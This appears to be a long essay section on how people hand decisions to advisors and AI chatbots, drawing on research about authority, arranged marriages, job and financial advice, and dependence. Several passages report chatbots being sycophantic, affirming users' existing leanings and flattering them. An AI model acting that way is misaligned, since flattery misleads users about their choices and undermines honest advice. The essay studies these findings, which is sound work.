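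By that standard, some workplace AI gives commands, though the employer has the power to enforce them. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) distinguishes systems that support a worker's decision, systems that make a decision the worker then has to explain, and systems that direct work people must follow. One worker said such a system was "like a new manager" and that someone came in once a week to check that staff were following it.

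A chatbot consulted at home has no such power, even if the user wants it to. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations and found some users who called the chatbot "Master" or "owner" and asked its permission for basic decisions. These users had asked for orders and could close the window at any time, so the chatbot was deciding at their request. The researchers rated the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions as severe in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

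### A bride who has never seen anyone refuse

Suppose a bride may refuse the man her parents propose, but nobody she knows has ever refused. The lack of refusals doesn't show whether she could use her veto in practice, because it could arise in two very different kinds of household. In one, the parents dread a refusal, so they sound their daughter out early and never propose a man she would turn down. In the other, the daughter expects disgrace or a beating if she refuses, so she never considers it.

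The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, point out a similar problem in firms. Subordinates may not propose projects they expect their boss to reject, so a powerful boss might overrule hardly anyone. Counting how often she overrules them could therefore understate her control.

The penalty for refusing is better evidence of how far a choice has been handed over. Medieval English law let some heirs veto a marriage, but they had to pay for doing so. A lord who was guardian to a young heir under the feudal system of knight service had a say in the heir's marriage, and selling this right became customary. According to *Forfeiture of Marriage*, an entry in an old law dictionary, a male ward who refused an equal match had to pay his guardian the value of the marriage when he came of age, which was either the amount someone had genuinely offered for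 it or, if the guardian preferred, the amount a jury assessed.

What the bride knows also matters. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which is about research teams that include AI, treats a person's approval as substantive only if they can inspect the evidence, request further checks and override a recommendation. Many Indian women chose a husband jointly with their parents but first met him on the wedding day, so they must have approved him mainly on other people's descriptions.

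The bride can therefore veto the proposal if she can learn about the man and could bear the consequences of refusing, such as a family quarrel and another round of introductions. If she would lose her home or safety by refusing, the proposal is a command, even if a priest asks for her consent. Sometimes nobody, including the parents, knows what would happen until the first daughter refuses.

### A user who types "just tell me"

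A user who has compared two flats for a month and finds them equally good might type "just tell me" to a chatbot as a way of tossing a coin. A nurse might type the same words and resign that evening because of the reply. Only the nurse has handed over the decision. The flat-hunter may even reject the chatbot's pick, since people's reactions to a coin toss tend to reflect what they already wanted, according to research cited in *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026).

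The message alone is therefore a request for a recommendation. It becomes a decision on request if the user treats the answer as final. Sharma and colleagues describe clear cases in which users asked Claude to "give me the script" for romantic messages, used its texts with little or no change, and came back for the next one, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. In their view, deference is harmful only if it leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that don't fit their own values.

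How far a choice is handed over also depends on the AI's reply. If ChatGPT follows OpenAI's August 2025 rule on break-up questions, a user who asks it for a decision gets help with the options instead.

### Formal and real authority

The nurse has the right to choose her own job. Aghion and Tirole call this kind of right formal authority and distinguish it from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. In their model, a boss has the right to decide, and a subordinate investigates possible projects and proposes one. With an AI advisor, the user is in the boss's position and the chatbot is in the subordinate's.

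In the model, the boss has probability E of discovering which project suits her best, and the subordinate has probability e of discovering which one suits him best. If the boss knows, she picks her own project. If only the subordinate knows, she approves his, because choosing blindly could be worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority in (1 − E) × e of cases.

Suppose a user reaches an independent view with probability 0.2, and the advisor has an answer with probability 0.9. The user settles 20% of the questions, the advisor settles 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, and neither has an answer to the other 8%. If the user's probability falls to 0.05, the advisor's share rises to 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5%, even though the user's rights have not changed.

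The model also helps explain why the user's probability might fall. Let B be the value of the best choice to the user, and α the fraction of that value she expects from the advisor's choice. She gets B if she forms her own view and can expect αeB if she doesn't, so forming a view is worth (1 − αe)B to her. She puts in effort until the burden of a little more would outweigh the gain.

If she expects two-thirds of the value from the advisor's choice and e is 0.9, an independent view is worth 0.4B. If she comes to trust the advisor completely, α is 1 and the view is worth only 0.1B, a quarter as much. If the effort needed to raise her probability of reaching a view a little further is proportional to the probability she has already reached, that probability also drops to a quarter, from 0.2 to 0.05. This can happen even if the advice hasn't improved, so a user who wrongly trusts a flattering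 chatbot will stop checking just as readily.

In the model, a boss with too many subordinates or too little time investigates less and approves more. A job offer that expires on Friday could lead the nurse to do the same.

Aghion and Tirole also describe "contingent delegation", in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the boss can stop him afterwards only at a large loss. The boss then overrules him only when the mistake is serious. An AI agent that has already sent its user's resignation letter leaves the user in the boss's position.

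The distinction also explains the influence of the Indian go-between. She had no right to decide anything, but parents who barely knew the other family depended on what she told them.

The model fits a chatbot less well in some ways. Subordinates work harder when they expect to get their way, so a boss gains something by interfering less. A chatbot doesn't work harder when its user stops overruling it, so the user loses control without that benefit. The 72% figure also depends on the advisor reaching its answer independently. A sycophantic chatbot often gives the answer the user was already leaning towards, in which case the user has largely made the decision, perhaps without realizing it.

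Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, study when an organization should give a decision to an employee and when to an AI system. The AI's choice may suit the organization better, but the employee needs a reason to keep learning about the options. When that effort matters, the organization is more likely to leave the decision with the employee and to invest less in making the AI reliable. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) describes the risk that people stop making the effort as falling asleep at the wheel. Someone using a chatbot at home has no organization to give them a reason to keep learning.

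An advisor can have real authority without recommending anything. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system can acquire real authority by proposing the menu of options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers still sign off. Suppose a chatbot gives a couple with credit-card debt four ways to invest their savings and never mentions paying off the card. It may have more influence on their decision than a chatbot that recommends one investment and explains why, since the couple can at least argue with a recommendation.

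### What people ask chatbots to settle

*LLMs as Oracles*, from September 2026, measures how often people ask a chatbot to settle personal questions. Cheng and colleagues sorted these questions into four tasks and, for each task, paired an oracle role for the AI with a non-oracle one.

| Task | Oracle role | Example | Non-oracle role | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Understanding oneself or others** | Interpreter | Does this text mean she is upset? | Contextualizer | What are some ways to read this text? |
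| **Judging right and wrong** | Evaluator | Was my manager unfair? | Deliberator | What would make the criticism fair or unfair? |
| **Choosing what to do** | Decision-maker | What should I do this evening? | Strategist | What could I do this evening? |
| **Expressing oneself** | Ghost-writer | Write a text saying I can't come | Editor | Make my draft warmer |

The strategist role provides options. The decision-maker role covers both recommendations and decisions made on request, because the researchers labelled what people asked for and did not observe what they did with the answer. The typology also covers beliefs, which the six steps leave out even though a belief can narrow a choice. For example, if the chatbot says that a text message means its sender is upset, the user may see only one thing to do next.

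In two public collections of AI conversations, more than 90% of questions about understanding and judgment were oracle-style. About 45% of questions about what to do were oracle-style, so people asked for options slightly more often than for a decision.

The researchers also collected donated chat histories from 52 Americans who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters. The donors' 140,834 messages dated from December 2022 to August 2026. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled the messages. In a test, it agreed with each of two human annotators on a little over 70% of messages.

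The odds that a given donor's personal question was an oracle-style request rose by 40% a year (odds ratio 1.40). If half of a donor's personal questions were oracle-style one year, about 58% would be the next year. Requests for interpretations and decisions both rose, while requests for options fell.

Oracle-style requests stayed roughly flat as a share of all messages, partly because donors asked the AI to write personal messages for them less often. But donors sent about twice as many messages each year, and the number of oracle-style requests they made more than doubled.

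The rise is less certain for people in general. Only 52 of the 139 people who qualified completed the study, and people willing to upload their chats may not be typical. In WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, the overall oracle share showed no significant change. The chatbots also changed a great deal over the four years the donated chats cover, so people may have asked for more decisions partly because the answers got better.

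Donors underestimated how much they used AI in oracle roles. Before seeing the analysis, they named the roles they used most. When an oracle role was actually among a donor's top three, the donor left it out or ranked it near the bottom in 49% of cases, compared with 19% for other roles. Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named their most common role. Some may have understood the categories differently from the AI labeller, but 92% agreed afterwards that the report described their use accurately. One wrote, "I did not realize how much I guess I rely on the AI".

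When asked how they wanted AI to respond to personal questions, 24 donors chose an equal balance of direction and help with their own thinking. Another 22 leaned towards help with their thinking, and only six leaned towards being told what to do.

Cheng and colleagues then tested whether people make more oracle-style requests when they think they are talking to an AI. They had 520 people discuss a work or relationship decision with a partner labelled either AI or human. These requests made up 20.0% of messages to partners labelled AI and 11.1% of messages to those labelled human.

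Both partners were AI. The researchers instructed the "human" one to play another participant, so the two differed in behaviour as well as label. The gap was about as large in the participants' second messages (16.9% against 7.9%), written after seeing only one reply, but that reply could already have influenced them.

A separate three-week trial with 1,015 people suggests that a chatbot's behaviour does matter. Oracle-style requests made up 5.4% of messages to a sycophantic chatbot, 5.5% to one that contradicted users, and 4.4% to a balanced one. The label probably explains some of the gap in the first experiment, but how much is unclear.

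### When trusted advice changes nothing

Asking for a decision is different from following one. In a UK trial, 75% of participants reported following an AI's advice, but we can't tell from their reports what they would have done without it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, included a group that received no advice.

Participants decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, knowing that the researchers would carry out the winner's choice. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. This time the researchers told everyone truthfully whether their partner was a person or an AI.

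People rated the AI as more rational and trustworthy than the human advisors, and its advice as more convincing. These differences were large, each about 0.9 standard deviations or more. But donations did not differ to a statistically significant degree, averaging £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. A small effect is still possible, since the uncertainty around each average is about £4 either way.

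In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the AI had little real authority over the donations, even though people trusted it. Most participants probably already had a view, since everyone in the advice groups named an amount before the chat, and that amount strongly predicted the final one. A nurse considering a clinic in a city she has never visited has much less to base a view on, so the result may not apply to her.

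The AI also seldom gave people a reason to change their minds. It affirmed what the user was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. When the researchers asked the same model directly how to split the prize, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, close to the human advisors' £35.90. Maier and colleagues think the AI was accommodating the user's perspective, which would mean the participants influenced its answer more than it influenced theirs.

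## Whether choices guided by others turn out better

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for when people should let someone else's decision replace their own. Under his normal justification condition, deferring is justified if it makes a person act better on the reasons that already apply to them than they would by deciding for themselves. For the nurse with a job offer in another city, these reasons include the higher pay and a sick parent who lives nearby. An advisor meets the condition if she would act on those reasons more reliably by following its advice.

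Raz was mainly explaining the authority of governments, but his test also suits advisors. It compares two ways of deciding over many occasions, so an advisor can pass and still be wrong sometimes. Suppose that on questions of a certain kind the nurse picks the better option 60% of the time and the advisor does so 70% of the time. If she always follows the advisor, she gets 70%. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, she acts on her own view every time and is back to 60%. Raz therefore held that an authority's direction should replace a person's own weighing of the reasons instead of becoming one more thing to weigh. To beat 70%, the nurse would have to recognise the particular cases in which the advisor is likely to be wrong. (Raz added an independence condition for matters on which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well.)

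John Stuart Mill gave a reason to expect outsiders to usually fail this test. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. He was objecting to compulsion, and was happy for others to offer advice and even press it on people. But his argument is stronger for some choices than for others. The nurse knows best how much she would miss her parent, but she has no special knowledge of rents or of which clinics are hiring. If Mill is right, outside guidance should work best where general facts settle most of the question, as with investing savings, and worst where the answer depends on how two particular people get on.

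L. A. Paul raised a different difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some choices lead to experiences that people cannot imagine beforehand and that change what they care about. Paul's main example is having a child. If the woman whose suitor doesn't want children turns him down and becomes a mother, she may come to value motherhood above almost everything else. If she marries him, she may come to prize a life that would once have seemed empty to her. She might be glad of her choice either way, so her later satisfaction can't show which choice was better by the standards she has now.

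She could ask parents and childless couples how their lives turned out, and an advisor that has absorbed thousands of such accounts might have more information about this than she does. Paul replies that averages don't show how she herself will respond, and that relying on them alone means setting aside her own point of view. Paul suggests she ask instead whether she wants to find out who she would become. Outside help can still be useful, since a violent or heavily indebted husband is bad by almost anyone's standards, both before and after the wedding. But the difficulty limits what surveys of married people can prove, because a wife who says she is content after twenty years may have married well or may have come to want what she got.

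### Love matches and arranged marriages

*Love Matches and Arranged Marriages* (Xu and Whyte, 1990) found that wives in love matches in the Chinese city of Chengdu were more satisfied than wives in arranged marriages, however long they had been married. Differences in the women's backgrounds did not explain the gap. The result contradicts an old saying that love matches start hot and grow cold, while arranged marriages start cold and grow hot. The sociologist Robert Blood had found some support for the saying among couples in Japan in the 1960s.

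Whyte (2020), in *Confronting puzzles in understanding Chinese family change*, describes the sample as a representative group of 586 women in Chengdu who had ever married. They had first married between 1933 and 1987, the year of the survey. Parents had arranged many of the older women's marriages but almost none of the youngest women's, so there were few recent arranged marriages to compare with recent love matches. Even women who chose their own husbands had fairly limited choice. Well into the 1980s, most brides in Chengdu married their first boyfriend, and state employees needed their work unit's approval to marry. The survey did not include husbands.

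*Relationship outcomes in Indian-American love-based and arranged marriages* (Regan, Lakhanpal and Anguiano, 2012) compared questionnaire answers from 28 people in arranged marriages and 30 in love matches, and found no difference in love, satisfaction or commitment. All the participants were Indian people living in the United States, and they had been married for ten years on average. The researchers called them "extremely—and equally—happy", as quoted in Cal State L.A.'s *When it comes to love, arranged marriages rate the same* (2012). "Equally" is too strong, because with groups this small a standard statistical test would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation slightly more than half the time.

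Sorokowski, Groyecka-Bernard and colleagues (2024), in *Love Components in Free-Choice and Arranged Marriages Among Five Non-Western Populations*, questioned ten times as many people. Their 598 participants rated intimacy, passion and commitment in their marriages on a three-point scale. With all five societies combined, the researchers found no significant difference between free-choice and arranged marriages, and no sign that love developed differently over time. The direction of the difference varied between societies.

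| Society | Chose freely | Arranged | Where love was higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bhotiya, Himalayas** | 42 | 68 | Free choice (intimacy, passion) |
| **Igbo, Nigeria** | 15 | 83 | No clear difference |
| **Kimeru, Kenya** | 107 | 17 | No clear difference |
| **Meru, Tanzania (women only)** | 21 | 97 | Arranged (intimacy, passion) |
| **Tsimane', Bolivia** | 48 | 100 | Free choice (intimacy, commitment) |

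Among the Bhotiya, the gap in intimacy appeared only in marriages of more than about ten years, where arranged couples scored very slightly lower, contrary to the saying (2.94 against 2.99 out of 3). Every Bhotiya participant gave the highest possible answers on commitment. When nearly everyone scores close to the top, a survey has little room to detect a difference. Hedrih (2026), in *Free-choice and arranged marriages do not differ in their love scores*, adds that the researchers did not report checking whether the translated questions measured the same thing in each language.

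### Why satisfaction scores mislead

None of these researchers could assign people to marriages at random, and couples whose parents chose for them differ from other couples in ways that also affect happiness. *How Love Emerges in Arranged Marriages* (Epstein, Pandit and Thakar, 2013) suggests that love matches may look better in China, Turkey and some other places because the couples who make them tend to be richer. Families may also treat the two kinds of couple differently. *Socioeconomic benefits and limited parent–offspring disagreement in arranged marriages in Nepal* (Agey, Crippen and colleagues, 2023) reports that focus group participants in Nepal described social and financial benefits that only arranged couples receive. A couple there who chose each other might struggle because their parents withheld help, even if they had chosen well.

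Divorce distorts the scores too. Suppose 100 love matches and 100 arranged marriages each include 20 unhappy couples. If half of the unhappy love-match couples divorce and none of the arranged couples can, 11% of the remaining love matches will be unhappy (10 out of 90), compared with 20% of the arranged marriages, although both groups started out the same. There may also be an opposite bias, because people who cannot leave have good reason to make the best of a marriage, or to tell an interviewer that all is well. In Chengdu, according to Sorokowski and colleagues, love matches were less likely to end in divorce, so the loss of unhappy couples probably doesn't explain their higher scores.

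The most careful attempt to deal with selection is *Love and Money by Parental Match-Making* (Huang, Jin and Xu, 2010), which uses a sample of more than 8,000 couples from a 1991 survey in seven Chinese provinces. All the couples had consented to their marriages, and parents had helped to make 58% of the rural matches and 19% of the urban ones. Huang, Jin and Xu point out that selection could bias a simple comparison either way. Parental matchmaking could look worse than it is because young men with poor prospects are more likely to leave the search to their parents, or better than it is because capable, well-connected parents are more likely to take the search on.

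Huang, Jin and Xu estimated the effect of parental involvement by using differences in local custom. Parents had made far more of the previous generation's matches in some areas than in others, so two otherwise similar young men might find a wife in different ways simply because of where they lived. Parental involvement reduced marital harmony in both town and country. It also lowered the couple's joint income in the countryside, but raised it in the towns.

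The method works only if local custom affects harmony through matchmaking alone. That is doubtful, since a place where parents choose the bride may also expect her to obey her mother-in-law. The researchers controlled for other features of each area, which reduces this problem but can't remove it.

*Love, Money, and Parental Goods* (Huang, Jin and Xu, 2016) explains the result in a way that bears directly on Raz's test. In its model, a son gains (β + α)f from his marriage, where f is what the couple produce, including income and work at home, β is his share of it, and α is the love between him and his wife. His parents gain a fraction δ of his gain, because they care about him, plus γf, because they benefit directly from what the couple produce.

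Suppose β is 1 and there are two possible brides. With the first, f is 10 and α is 0.5, so the son gains 15. With the second, f is 12 and α is 0.2, so he gains 14.4 and should prefer the first. If γ and δ are both 0.5, his parents gain 12.5 from the first bride and 13.2 from the second. They would choose the second even though they care about his happiness, because some of their reasons apply to them and not to him. The results in the 2016 paper, which uses 6,334 couples from the same survey, fit this example. Couples whose parents had helped to match them had less harmony but more children, and the husbands believed more strongly in supporting their parents in old age.

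Parents may still save a son a long and expensive search for a wife, and the harmony scores don't measure that. A shy man in a remote village might do better with his parents' choice than by looking himself, even if they choose partly to suit themselves.

### Predicting who will suit whom

Even a disinterested advisor would need to know in advance which two people will get on. *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (Joel, Eastwick and Finkel, 2017) tested whether a computer could predict this. About 350 single people completed more than 100 measures of their traits and of what they wanted in a partner, then went on four-minute speed dates. The researchers used random forests, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees.

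The researchers divided one person's attraction to another into three parts: how much the first person tends to like people in general, how much people in general tend to like the second, and any particular liking between the two that remains after allowing for both. The model predicted 4% to 18% of the variation in the first part and 7% to 27% in the second. It could not predict the third at all, which is the part a matchmaker promises to find, although a four-minute date is very different from a marriage.

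Later research on established couples reached a similar conclusion. Joel and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality*, combined 43 studies covering 11,196 couples. People's accounts of their relationship, such as how committed they thought their partner was, predicted up to 45% of the variation in relationship quality at the start of a study. Facts about the individuals predicted up to 21%, and added nothing once the researchers knew how a person felt about the relationship. The models could barely predict whether a relationship would get better or worse.

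Eastwick and colleagues (2025), in *A worldwide test of the predictive validity of ideal partner preference matching*, surveyed more than 10,000 people in 43 countries and found that people rated partners somewhat more highly when the partners matched their stated ideals, though the effect was very small for any single trait.

These results suggest that an advisor can help by screening out people who would make almost anyone miserable, but has little basis for choosing among the rest. They support the practice of Indian families who let a daughter meet several acceptable men and choose for herself. However, all of these studies relied on questionnaires, which can miss things people don't report about themselves. A go-between or a chatbot could know some of those things. The go-between in Padmanabhan's family had watched the young people at weddings for years, and a chatbot might have years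 of a user's messages.

### Advice on jobs

Career advice is easier to test because researchers can give it to some people at random and then compare their interviews and wages with other people's. For *Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost*, Belot, Kircher and Muller (2019) invited about 300 jobseekers in Edinburgh to search for real vacancies on the researchers' website once a week for twelve weeks. Half also saw suggestions of other occupations that might suit them, based on labour market data. These jobseekers considered a wider range of jobs and got more interviews, especially if they had been searching narrowly and had been out of work for a few months. The trial was too small to show whether they found more jobs.

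A much larger French trial of a job-search website found no effect over 18 months on employment, on how widely people searched or on well-being. The site, Bob Emploi, used jobseekers' own details and labour-market data to give them search tips and recommend occupations and places to try. Ben Dhia and colleagues (2022), in *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?*, worked with the public employment agency on the trial of 212,277 people. They encouraged a random group to use the site, then compared everyone in that group with everyone else. Users did take up some of the tips and made more use of public employment services.

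Many people in the encouraged group never used the site, which dilutes any measured benefit to those who did. With more than 200,000 people, though, a large benefit should still have been visible. In Edinburgh, Belot and her colleagues put the suggested vacancies straight into people's search results, while Bob Emploi users had to act on the advice themselves.

Belot, Kircher and Muller later tested automated suggestions with long-term unemployed people in the UK. In *Do the Long-Term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice during Online Job Search?* (2022), they report that those who used the search tool at least once were more likely to find stable work. This result is encouraging but depends on a subgroup of participants.

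Good advice can also become less useful as more people receive it. Altmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, varied the share of Danish jobseekers in each region who got online recommendations. Where fewer than half received them, recipients' earnings and working hours rose by roughly 9% over the following year. Where more people received them, the gains shrank because recipients competed for similar vacancies.

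None of these tools was a chatbot, but Otis and colleagues (2024) tested one in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. For five months, 640 Kenyan small-business owners had either a GPT-4-based mentor on WhatsApp or a standard business guide. Business advice is close to career advice but not the same. On average the mentor made no difference. Entrepreneurs who had been doing well before the trial did about 15% better with it, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. Judging by the message logs, the struggling entrepreneurs seem to have brought it harder problems. On Raz's test, then, the mentor deserved deference from the entrepreneurs who had been doing well but not from those who had been struggling.

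### A push from a coin

In *Heads or Tails* (2021), the economist Steven Levitt reports on a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. Visitors tossed it more than 20,000 times, on questions such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship. One side meant making the change, and the other meant leaving things as they were. The advice was random, and visitors were free to ignore it.

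On important decisions, people whose coin toss favored a change were more likely to make one, and six months later they were happier on average than those whose toss favored staying put. Because chance alone determined the groups, differences in people's circumstances can't easily explain this. Friends and relatives surveyed about some of the participants gave answers that broadly agreed with the participants' own. Levitt concluded that people may be too cautious about major changes.

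The participants had chosen to visit a website about hard decisions, and many did not answer the later surveys. The trial measured the effect of changing only for people whom a coin could sway, and most people in steady jobs or contented marriages are not among them. It suggests that undecided people should lean towards change, but it doesn't show that tossing a coin beats thinking, because it compared heads with tails and had no group who decided without a coin.

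Still, the result complicates Mill's argument. These people knew their own circumstances, which had no bearing on how the coin landed, yet many of them still seem to have stayed too long where they were. An advisor could help them without knowing much about them, just by being less afraid of change than they are. A chatbot that agrees with whatever its user already leans towards would not push someone inclined to stay, and it would needlessly encourage someone inclined to resign on impulse.

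### A simulated lifetime of financial advice

The case for AI advice looks strongest in decisions about money, where general facts matter most. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) simulated what would happen to people who followed a chatbot's advice for their whole lives, since nobody has yet done so.

The researchers first asked about 1,000 US adults to describe their finances to an AI advisor and ask it how much to spend and how to invest. They then simulated 1,000 people who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and can live to 89. For each year of a simulated person's life, they took a request from a real person of similar age, income and employment status, replaced the figures with the simulated person's own, and sent it to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A second AI model turned the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation then drew that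 year's pay, job losses and market returns at random.

Nearly all of the simulated people over 30 had substantial savings, and more than 99% owned shares, mostly through diversified funds. They held less in shares as they grew older, as standard economic theory recommends, and many retired with more than $1 million. By contrast, *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) reports that around 40% of the real people who wrote the requests had less than $10,000 in savings. The chatbot also raised things people had not asked about. It mentioned keeping money within easy reach in 83% of its replies, while only 6% of people had brought this up.

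But the comparison favors the AI, because the simulated people follow its advice every year. Real savers may know they should put money aside and still fail to do it, or may have to spend it on a child or a divorce. The difference between $1 million and $10,000 therefore reflects perfect obedience as well as the quality of the advice. It also reflects age, since one figure is for people at retirement and the other is for people of all ages.

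Converting the advice into dollar amounts introduces another problem. In the study's example, a 22-year-old earning $29,480 asks for a fairly safe way to start investing. The chatbot recommends saving 15% to 30% of income, starting with a $1,000 emergency fund and building it up to cover three to six months of essential spending. The second model took the midpoint of the range, 22.5%, or $6,633, and put $1,000 into safe assets and $5,633 into shares. But by the chatbot's figures, three months of essential spending would cost at least $4,000, so a person following the advice would have bought far fewer shares that year than the simulation assumed.

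The advice was weakest when circumstances changed. Simulated people cut their spending too sharply after losing a job, even when they had savings, and spent their money too slowly in retirement. The chatbot's advice also let the mix of investments drift with the market instead of adjusting it. When the researchers replaced the ordinary requests with a detailed one that described the person's full finances and asked for professional advice, spending became smoother, but the drift remained. GPT-5.2 was set to low reasoning and limited to 200 words, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models. Vereckey reports in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that the researchers also ran the simulation with GPT-5.6.

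Results also depended on who was asking. Simulated people who followed the advice given to women, or to people who knew less about finance, had about 4% less wealth at 60 than those who followed the advice given to men or to the financially knowledgeable. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) reports a gap of nearly 6% between people with and without experience of asking AI about money. Less wealth is not always worse, since someone who holds fewer shares also takes less risk. But a person who leaves out an important fact gets advice that doesn't fit their situation.

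Danielle Harrison, a financial planner in Missouri, ran into this when she asked an AI model how to structure her firm after her husband joined it. WNYC's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* reports that the model confidently recommended one type of company, then switched to another as she supplied more information. Harrison knew enough to keep adding details. This is a milder form of Mill's objection, because the advisor can learn what only the client knows, but only if the client realises that it matters.

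De Silva told Blumberg that AI advice is better than the ways many people make decisions, such as talking to friends and family. That may be true, but the simulation compares AI advice with economic theory and with what people already do. It doesn't simulate people who follow the advice of an uncle or of a human financial adviser, who may charge fees and have conflicts of interest.

### Advice that experts rate highly

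*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares AI advice with advice from other people, though it measures how good the advice looks instead of what happens to those who take it. The researchers took 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post they collected the highest-rated reply, another well-rated reply, and answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5. They then asked 161 people whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teaching, counselling and human resources, to judge the replies without knowing their source.

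The judges ranked both AI models above the best Reddit replies, and the gap grew when they considered which advice would help most over several months. GPT-4o, the older model, scored slightly better than GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy. One question was whether a reply seemed more focused on pleasing the person than on being objective, so the judges could apparently notice some flattery and still prefer the advice that contained it.

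Presentation probably explains part of the AI's lead. In a second study, the researchers had an AI model revise the Reddit replies, and 49 new judges compared them with revised GPT-4o answers. When the model was free to fill gaps in the Reddit replies, they grew from an average of 113 words to 317 and ranked first overall. When it followed the earlier judges' suggestions and kept the replies close to their original length, they averaged 120 words and ranked last. The longer replies may have contained better advice, but they also looked more thorough. Developers also train chatbots on human ratings, so raters can be expected to like their answers.

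Self-discipline is also a fairly easy subject for an outsider to advise on, because much of the advice, such as starting with small tasks and keeping regular hours, suits almost anyone. The judges' preferences are weaker evidence about whether AI would give better advice than a sister or an old friend on whether to leave a husband.

### Following the advice and feeling no better

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports on a randomised trial of 2,302 people in the UK, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Most participants spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a question concerning their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, everyone answered questions about what they had done and how they felt.

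About 75% of those who had discussed a personal question said they had followed the advice. So did almost 60% of the hobby group, which suggests that some people follow, or say they follow, whatever a chatbot recommends. People were less likely to act on career advice than on health advice (65% against 73%), possibly because changing jobs takes longer than following health advice such as going for a walk. They were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice.

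Their well-being did not improve compared with the hobby group's. They felt slightly worse immediately after the conversation, perhaps because they had spent 20 minutes on a problem, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. The measurements were precise enough to rule out all but a very small average benefit. People who followed the advice felt better than people who didn't, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. The most likely explanation is that people who were ready to change something were more likely both to act and to feel better.

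Giving the chatbot personal details in advance raised the share of people who followed its advice from 74% to 78%. People whose chatbot had these details also reported slightly higher well-being at the follow-up than those whose chatbot did not, but they felt no better than the hobby group. Mill would have expected an advisor to do better when it knew more about the person.

The trial provides little evidence about harm from bad advice, because a filter checked every message and replaced the dangerous ones before anyone saw them. The filter flagged very few messages. On review, the researchers judged that 0.09% of messages were potentially harmful, and that without the filter 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one.

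For major decisions, the greater weakness of the institute's study is its short follow-up. Levitt waited six months before asking people how a change had worked out, and the French researchers followed jobseekers for 18 months. A nurse who accepted a job in another city after a chat with GPT-4o would probably still have been working her notice at her old job when the institute asked how she felt.

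## Dependence: when the person can no longer do without the advisor

Dependence means being unable to do without an advisor. A nurse who has a chatbot check every employment contract relies on it, but she isn't dependent if she could read the next contract herself, even slowly, or ask a colleague who had signed a similar one. How often someone asks is therefore a poor measure of dependence. A couple might use ChatGPT to calm their arguments every week for years and still manage well without it.

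The nurse can become dependent on the chatbot in three ways. She may lose the skill of reading a contract because she has stopped practising, or never acquire it if she started asking chatbots at 18. She may lose her alternatives, because the colleague has moved away and she hasn't kept up with anyone else who could help. Practice can restore her skill, but it can't replace these people. Finally, she may lose her confidence, so that she reads the contract correctly but can't bring herself to sign until the chatbot agrees.

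The rise in oracle-style requests that Cheng and colleagues found could reflect any of these losses. It could also mean that people liked the answers and could stop asking whenever they wanted.

### Apprentices who left and clients who stayed

An apprentice needed his master at first, but their contract set an end date, by which he was supposed to be able to work alone. According to the 2019 study *Contracting for apprenticeship in early modern Europe*, he could also expect a new social, legal and political status. In England this included settlement, which entitled him to poor relief in the place where he had served.

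Many apprentices left early. In their working paper *Rules and Reality*, Minns and Wallis (2009) compared apprenticeship registers from London and Bristol with household tax listings. They matched 1,091 apprentices with their masters in London and 2,230 in Bristol. In London, about 70% of apprentices were living with their masters between the sixth and twenty-fourth months of the contract, but fewer than 40% were in the fourth year. Across the two cities, about half of the apprentices who should have been in the house were missing. Minns and Wallis conclude that contracts ended early about as often as apprentices completed them.

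An absent apprentice had not always broken his contract. Perhaps one in ten died during the term. Merchants' apprentices went overseas on their masters' business, and some apprentices in other trades came back a year or so before their terms ended. Others left to find better teaching. Benjamin Bangs, a shoemaker's apprentice, moved around London looking for the best workmen. In 1672 Bristol's officials complained that masters were taking money to let apprentices work where they liked, then helping them claim their rights after seven years as if they had stayed.

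Leaving early didn't always make an apprentice independent, since some had quarrelled with their masters or given up the trade. But even among those who stayed until late in the term, only about one in five still lived with their master after the seven years. Migrants to London left more slowly, and about a quarter were still with their masters in the ninth year. Minns and Wallis suggest that migrants had fewer contacts to help them find work, although some may have been making up for lost time. If a lack of contacts kept them there, these young men had learned the trade but had nowhere else to go.

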